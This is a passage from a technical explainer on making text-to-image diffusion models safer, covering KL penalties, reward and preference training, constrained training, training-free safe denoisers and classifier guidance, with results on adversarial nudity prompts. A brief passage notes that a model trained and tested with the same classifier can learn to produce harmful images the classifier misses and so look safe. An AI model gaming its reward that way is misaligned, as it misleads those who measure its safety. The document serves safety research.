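Its slope is zero where the log-odds of g equal the log-odds of g₀ minus r/λ. The penalty therefore multiplies the odds of a harmful image by exp(−r/λ). The table shows how large r/λ has to be for three prompts:

| Harmful share before training | r/λ for a share of 0.1% | r/λ for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.21% | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 16.0 |
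| 99.99% | 16.1 | 23.0 |

The same penalty applies to every prompt, so the most direct prompts for harmful content still produce it most often. A penalty value of 16.0 lowers the rate of harmful images to one in a million for the middle prompt, but only to about 0.11 percent for the last one.

No finite penalty brings the share to zero, because the reverse KL falls infinitely steeply as a missing mode's share starts to rise from zero. But when the share is one in a million, removing the remaining harmful images would lower the objective by only about a millionth of λ, so whether they remain depends mostly on the training procedure.

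If λ is zero, any model that never produces a flagged image is optimal, including one that always returns a blank image. Some developers therefore also reward image quality and closeness to the prompt.

### Training with a reward

In a typical method, the model generates a group of images for one prompt and a program assigns each image a reward. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward, then changes the parameters to make above-average images more likely and below-average ones less likely. If a classifier flags 4 of 16 images, and flagged images get a reward of −1 while the others get 0, the average is −0.25. After the subtraction, the flagged images have −0.75 and the others have +0.25.

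This requires the likelihood of each image, which a diffusion model doesn't provide directly. Choi and colleagues compare two substitutes. A trajectory-based estimate stores every step from noise to image and adds up the log probabilities of the steps. It works only with a sampler that adds fresh noise, because a deterministic sampler's steps have no spread and therefore no usable density. An ELBO-based estimate needs only the finished image. The program adds new noise to that image, measures the denoising loss, and treats a lower loss as a higher likelihood.

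In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Choi and colleagues found that the choice of likelihood estimate mattered more than the form of the objective. With the ELBO-based estimate, the model's score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, rose from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours. The method was 4.6 times as efficient as FlowGRPO, an earlier method that uses trajectories. These results show that reward training can change a model a great deal. They don't show that it can make a model safe, because the rewards concerned objects, legible text and image quality.

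With an ELBO-based estimate, a flagged image gets a negative score and the program raises the denoising loss on it. As the previous section described, this can badly damage a model. Here the KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the model near the reference. Using images from the current model or a recent version of it also helps, because the pressure to raise the loss fades once harmful images stop appearing.

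The training signal from rewards also fades before rare harmful content is gone. If 0.1 percent of a prompt's images are harmful, only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 contain at least one harmful image. If one in 10,000 is harmful, only 0.16 percent do. In all other groups, every image gets the same safety reward, so the model learns nothing about harm. Reward training is therefore much better at reducing the share of harmful images from 90 percent than from one in 10,000.

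Many methods also divide the scores by their standard deviation within the group. Choi and colleagues leave this step out because it gives too much influence to prompts that are very easy or very hard. That extra influence might be useful for safety, since a single flagged image in a group of 16 gets a score of −3.9 with the division and −0.94 without it.

Choi and colleagues also generate their training images without classifier-free guidance, because guided images follow a different distribution from the one whose likelihood the program estimates. Users normally apply guidance, so a developer who trains this way should measure the unsafe rate at the guidance weights users choose.

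The clearest recent safety result is in *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), which applies reward training to Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 646 nude body parts in the original model's images and 15 in the trained model's, a reduction of 98 percent. Recent competing methods left 18 to 23, and a gap of a few detections could easily be chance.

The count covers one kind of harm, and one image can contribute several detections. The result also comes from a version of the method that heavily penalises unsafe content and gives the model no positive examples. *SafeDiffusion-R1* warns that such strict suppression may affect related subjects.

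### Training on preferences

Preference optimisation replaces the reward with pairs of images for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For safety, the preferred image would be the harmless one. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), comes from language models, and its diffusion version again uses the denoising loss in place of the likelihood. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the loss for a pair as

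−ln σ(−kΔ),

where σ is the logistic function, k is a positive factor proportional to λ, and

Δ = change in loss on the preferred image − change in loss on the rejected image.

Both changes are relative to the reference model. The loss falls as Δ becomes more negative, that is, as the model gets better at denoising the preferred image relative to the rejected one.

DPO has the same target as reward training, but the reward is inferred from raters' choices. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one image over another equal the difference between their rewards. If raters choose the harmless image 99 percent of the time, this difference, r, is ln 99, or about 4.6. With λ at 0.5, r/λ is about 9.2, enough to lower the share of harmful images for a prompt from 90 percent to about 0.09 percent. But if raters always choose the harmless image, no finite r fits their choices. The loss then keeps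 falling as Δ goes to minus infinity, and λ no longer limits Δ.

Because only the difference counts, the model can also lower the loss by getting worse at both images. If its error rises by 0.1 on the preferred image and by 0.5 on the rejected one, Δ is −0.4 and the loss falls. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find that the standard objective can raise both errors. They scale down the rejected image's contribution to each update just enough that, to a first approximation, the error on the preferred image doesn't rise. This improved automatic measures of preference, appearance and match with the prompt, but their aim was to improve general quality, not to reduce harm.

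### Constraints on the distribution

A developer may find it easier to state a requirement than to choose the size of a penalty. *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro, 2024) minimises the forward KL from the training data to the model, subject to an upper limit on the forward KL from each of one or more other, desired distributions to the model.

Their algorithm gives each limit a multiplier m, which starts at zero. It trains the model on the ordinary loss plus m times the loss on the desired images. If the loss on those images is still above its limit, the algorithm raises m, and otherwise it lowers m, though never below zero. Then it trains again. A weighted sum of two forward KLs has the same minimum as a single forward KL from the mixture

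(training data + m × desired distribution) / (1 + m),

so the ideal constrained model reproduces this mixture.

If the desired distribution contains only the harmless images, the harmful share of the mixture is h/(1 + m). When h is 1.21 percent, reducing that share to 0.1 percent requires an m of about 11, and reducing it to one in a million requires an m of about 12,100. As m grows, the method approaches training on filtered data.

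A limit of b nats on the forward KL from the harmless images to the model guarantees that the model's harmful share is at most 1 − exp(−b), whatever else the model has learned. With b at 0.01, that is about 1 percent. But the original mixture already satisfies any limit above 0.0122 nats, so only a lower one would change anything. Guaranteeing a share of at most one in a million requires a limit of about a millionth of a nat, and developers can't measure the divergence nearly that accurately. A limit of 100 nats, roughly the gap between bound and likelihood in the experiments of Song and colleagues, allows almost any share.

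For real networks, Khalafi and colleagues prove only that the trained model is close to the ideal mixture in total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of images. The distance depends on the number of denoising steps, the network's capacity and its errors. At a distance of 0.01, the share of harmful images could still be one percentage point higher than in the ideal mixture.

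Their experiments use constraints to make rare content more common, not to suppress it. On a set of handwritten digits with few 4s, 5s and 7s, the constrained model generated these digits more often, and FID improved from 15.9 to 13.4. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, three of them under-represented, FID improved from 36.0 to 27.3. They also fine-tuned a model on a digit it had never seen. Without a constraint, the model soon overfitted to the new digit, but a constraint kept it generating the old digits as well. For safety, the method may therefore be most useful alongside a filter or a penalty, to protect rare legitimate images such as medical photographs.

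### Objectives that leave the target unchanged

Some methods depart from maximum likelihood without changing what the ideal model generates. In Direct Discriminative Optimization, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, the program shows the model real images and images from a frozen reference copy. The loss is

−average over real images of ln d − average over reference images of ln(1 − d),

where d = model density / (model density + reference density). This is the loss of a classifier that has to tell real images from generated ones, with d as its probability that an image is real. The best possible classifier has the data density in place of the model density, so the loss is lowest when the two are equal. At that optimum, g equals h.

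For numerical reasons, Zheng and colleagues raise the density ratio to a power β below 1. The optimum then overshoots and becomes proportional to

data density × (data density / reference density)^(1/β − 1).

This overcorrects the reference model's errors. Suppose the data are 1.21 percent harmful but the reference produces only 0.6 percent. With β at 0.5, the optimum is about 2.4 percent harmful, twice the share in the data. If the reference had produced too many harmful images, the optimum would have too few. In practice, Zheng and colleagues use much smaller values of β and stop each round of training before it converges, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

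On ImageNet images 512 pixels wide, the method improved FID without guidance from 1.96 to 1.26. Each round took less than 1 percent of the original training, though the best results needed many rounds. On CIFAR-10, further likelihood training brought no improvement. The method's gains were in fidelity to the data, and the tests did not measure harmful output. A developer could use filtered images as the real ones, but training would still only weakly discourage rare harmful content. If 1.21 percent of the reference images were harmful, they would contribute only 0.0084 to the loss at the start of training.

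Distribution Matching Distillation trains a fast student model to imitate a slow teacher by minimising the reverse KL. A third network learns the score of the student's current output, and the difference between this score and the teacher's shows how to change each generated image. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this method to cut a video model from 50 steps to 4. They also describe its usual side effects, including oversaturated colours and missing modes. The teacher's distribution remains the target, so if a prompt usually gives harmful results, those results are likely to survive distillation.

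### Recovering the safe part of a prediction

A sampler can aim for zero harmful output without any further training. The network's ideal estimate of the clean image, an average over all the possible originals, has a safe part and an unsafe part. If u is the probability that the original was harmful, then

ordinary estimate = (1 − u) × safe estimate + u × unsafe estimate,

where the safe estimate averages over the harmless originals only and the unsafe estimate over the harmful ones. Solving for the safe estimate gives

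safe estimate = ordinary estimate + u/(1 − u) × (ordinary estimate − unsafe estimate).

Suppose the harmless images are at 0 and the harmful ones at 10 on the line with two hills. If u is 0.2, the ordinary estimate is 2. The formula adds 0.25 × (2 − 10) = −2, which moves the estimate to 0.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, prove this relation and build a sampler on it. The formula has the same form as guidance away from harmful images, but its weight varies with the image and the noise level. The weight is u/(1 − u), the odds that the image will turn out harmful. If every term were exact, the sampler would draw from the data distribution with the harmful images removed. In a two-dimensional example, halving the correct weight let some samples into the unsafe region, and doubling it also kept samples out of the surrounding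 safe area.

The correction matters most when u is high, which is also when it is most sensitive to errors in the ordinary estimate, because it multiplies them by 1/(1 − u). For a prompt whose images are 90 percent harmful, u is 0.9 at the start of sampling, so errors grow tenfold.

The practical sampler only roughly approximates the one in the theorem, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Kim and colleagues estimate the unsafe part by averaging a few hundred or a few thousand stored unsafe images, with more weight on those closer to the current noisy image. Calculating u would require a pass through the whole training set at every step, so they instead use the average closeness to the stored images, multiplied by a constant that the developer tunes. They apply the correction only in the early, noisy steps because it damages details in later ones. When they combine it with a text-based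 method, they also switch it off below a chosen threshold.

### Results for nudity and other harms

Kim and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three sets of adversarial prompts for nudity, using 515 stored images. They combined it with two methods that work through text. One is *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the 2022 method whose creators also introduced the I2P prompts. The other, SAFREE, finds unsafe words in the prompt and alters their encodings. ESD and another fine-tuning method, RECE, served as comparisons. The first three columns of figures give unsafe rates according to NudeNet:

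| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 |
| ESD | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% | 27.4 |
| RECE | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% | 33.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + safe denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.6 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 |
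| SAFREE + safe denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.6 |

The safe denoiser lowered the unsafe rate in every combination. The gain over Safe Latent Diffusion was largest on the MMA-Diffusion prompts. Attackers optimise these prompts to produce nudity without describing it openly, which gives a method based on words few cues. On these prompts, the safe denoiser alone gave an unsafe rate of 63.3 percent, slightly worse than SAFREE alone.

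Even the best combination only reduced the share of unsafe MMA-Diffusion images from 96.2 to 46.9 percent. If all the prompts behaved alike, that drop would correspond to an r/λ of about 3.4. Reaching 0.1 percent from the same starting point would require an r/λ of about 10.1.

The results were weaker for a mixture of harms. CoPro is a set of prompts in seven categories. With 3,000 stored images, the safe denoiser alone lowered the average probability of inappropriate content on these prompts from 22.3 to 18.7 percent, according to the Q16 classifier. Adding it to SAFREE lowered the average from 15.3 to 14.4 percent but raised the probabilities for illegal activity and shocking content. On Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, the unsafe rate on the Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 30.4 to 20.3 percent.

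Two simpler experiments show how much the outcome depends on what is being excluded. When Kim and colleagues prompted an ImageNet model for Chihuahuas but used the safe denoiser to exclude them, the share of images that a classifier recognised as Chihuahuas fell from 68 percent to zero. Precision, a measure of how realistic the images are, fell from 0.72 to 0.62, and recall, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.63 to 0.58. When they tried to exclude women from a model of faces, the share of female faces fell only from 64.0 to 55.6 percent. A few hundred images may be enough to cover a narrow category like Chihuahuas but too few for a broad one like women.

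Stored images can also represent content that is not named in a prompt. Given a prompt for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitated Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. With four versions of the painting as the stored images, the sampler avoided Munch's style and still drew Barbie. The correction added 0.02 seconds to the original model's 3.18 seconds per image, while SAFREE added about one second.

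### Guidance from descriptions and classifiers

Safe Latent Diffusion needs no stored images, only a text that describes unsafe content. In the notation used earlier for guidance, it changes the estimate to

D₀ + w(D₁ − D₀) − μ(Dₛ − D₀),

where Dₛ is the network's estimate when its prompt is the unsafe description. The weight μ varies during sampling. Kim and colleagues criticise how it does so, because it grows with the difference between the estimates for the prompt and the unsafe description, although a large difference suggests that the image is safe. The odds in their own formula change in the right direction.

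A classifier can supply the correction instead of a text. The score of the safe distribution is the ordinary score plus the gradient of ln(1 − u), where 1 − u is the probability that denoising the noisy image will produce a safe one. The safe denoiser targets the same distribution by a different method.

Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, trained such classifiers on very few labels. The target distribution is the model's density multiplied by the probability that an image is acceptable. For a model that generated churches, they labelled 30 images that had stock-photo watermarks and a larger number of clean ones. They trained five classifiers on different selections of the clean images and multiplied their scores, so a single low score was enough to reject an image. The share of images with watermarks fell from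 11.4 to 0.76 percent.

People rather than a classifier counted the remaining watermarks, which makes this result more trustworthy than most. But watermarks are easy to recognise and were common at the start. If harmful content appears in one in 100,000 images, someone would have to look through about a million to find ten examples. Yoon and colleagues likewise note that once their method works, collecting ten more bad images could mean labelling about a thousand good ones.

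Most safety classifiers are designed for finished pictures, so during sampling they are usually applied to the network's current estimate of the clean image instead of the noisy one. That estimate is an average of all the possible originals. The classifier therefore scores one averaged image, when the correct quantity is the average of its scores over the possible originals. The averaged image can also be a blur unlike any picture the classifier was trained on.

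Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that guidance needs a true probability, and a classifier can rank images correctly without providing one. If its output were the square of the true probability, for instance, the ranking would be the same but the guidance would be twice as strong. Such errors can push the image away from anything the model would normally generate.

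Na and colleagues change the encoded prompt instead. At each step, their method estimates the clean image, rates its safety, and calculates how to alter the encoding to raise that rating. The network then makes its estimate with the altered encoding. They prove that a small alteration has the same effect as adding a guidance term to the model's score. This term favours images that become more likely as the encoding moves in the safer direction. The resulting distribution isn't exactly the safe one, but the image stays close to what the model generates for some prompt. In tests on nudity, violence and artists' styles, they report that the method removed the targeted content better than fine-tuning methods and other corrections at sampling time, while the images kept the main meaning of the prompt.

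*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) combines guidance with rewards. The image model stays frozen, and a small second network sets how strongly to intervene at selected steps. Each intervention subtracts part of the change that an unsafe description would make to the noise estimate. It affects only the components that the user's prompt shifts in the same direction, and it never removes more than the prompt contributes.

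During training, the second network receives a reward whenever the predicted harm score falls. It loses reward for strong interventions and for moving far from the image the model would otherwise have made, a penalty that works much like λ. It receives a further reward at the end for the finished image's appearance, safety and match with the prompt. The intermediate rewards help because a single score at the end doesn't show which of the many steps went wrong. Han and Lee report that the method beats existing ones on both standard and adversarial prompts and preserves image quality.

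### What classifier errors do to the target

With any of these methods, the model can be only as safe as the definition of harm it receives. Suppose 90 of every 100 images for a prompt are harmful, and the classifier misses 5 percent of those. An infinite penalty removes every flagged image and leaves 10 harmless images and 4.5 harmful ones, so 31 percent of the output is still harmful, and increasing r cannot lower that share. For prompts that ask for harmful content, the classifier's misses can easily matter more than the strength of the penalty.

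Han and Lee use NudeNet as part of their reward, and much of the field uses it to measure results. If the same classifier supplies both the reward and the test, a model that has learned to produce harmful images the classifier misses will look safe. Human reviewers, or at least a different classifier, would give a fairer measurement.

False alarms cause the opposite error, and strong penalties magnify it. Many classifiers give graded scores. If the penalty is proportional to the score and r/λ is 16.0, a medical photograph that scores 0.3 becomes about 120 times rarer for its prompt. Legitimate images of this kind nearly disappear, while average output quality could stay the same.

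The KL penalty does little to prevent such losses. It increases by only about 0.01 λ when the model drops a harmless mode that holds 1 percent of a prompt's images, while the penalty for each harmful image at this setting is 16 λ.

### Corrections that users can remove

A company that runs the model on its own servers can update a sampling correction by adding reference images or replacing a classifier, without retraining the model, and users can't switch the correction off. However, the safe denoiser requires the company to keep a collection of unsafe images, so it can't be used for material that is illegal to possess.

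If the weights are public, the user controls the sampler. The safe denoiser, Safe Latent Diffusion, text embedding guidance and Han and Lee's second network all leave the image model's parameters unchanged. A user who runs the model with an ordinary sampler therefore samples from the original distribution, with the same share of harmful images.

Reward and preference training change the parameters, so the effect remains when someone else runs the model. The effect is harder to remove but not permanent, because users can fine-tune the safer version, or return to the earlier one if the developer has already published it. Even fine-tuning on harmless images made Friedrich and colleagues' models less safe, and it could well do the same to a reward-trained model.
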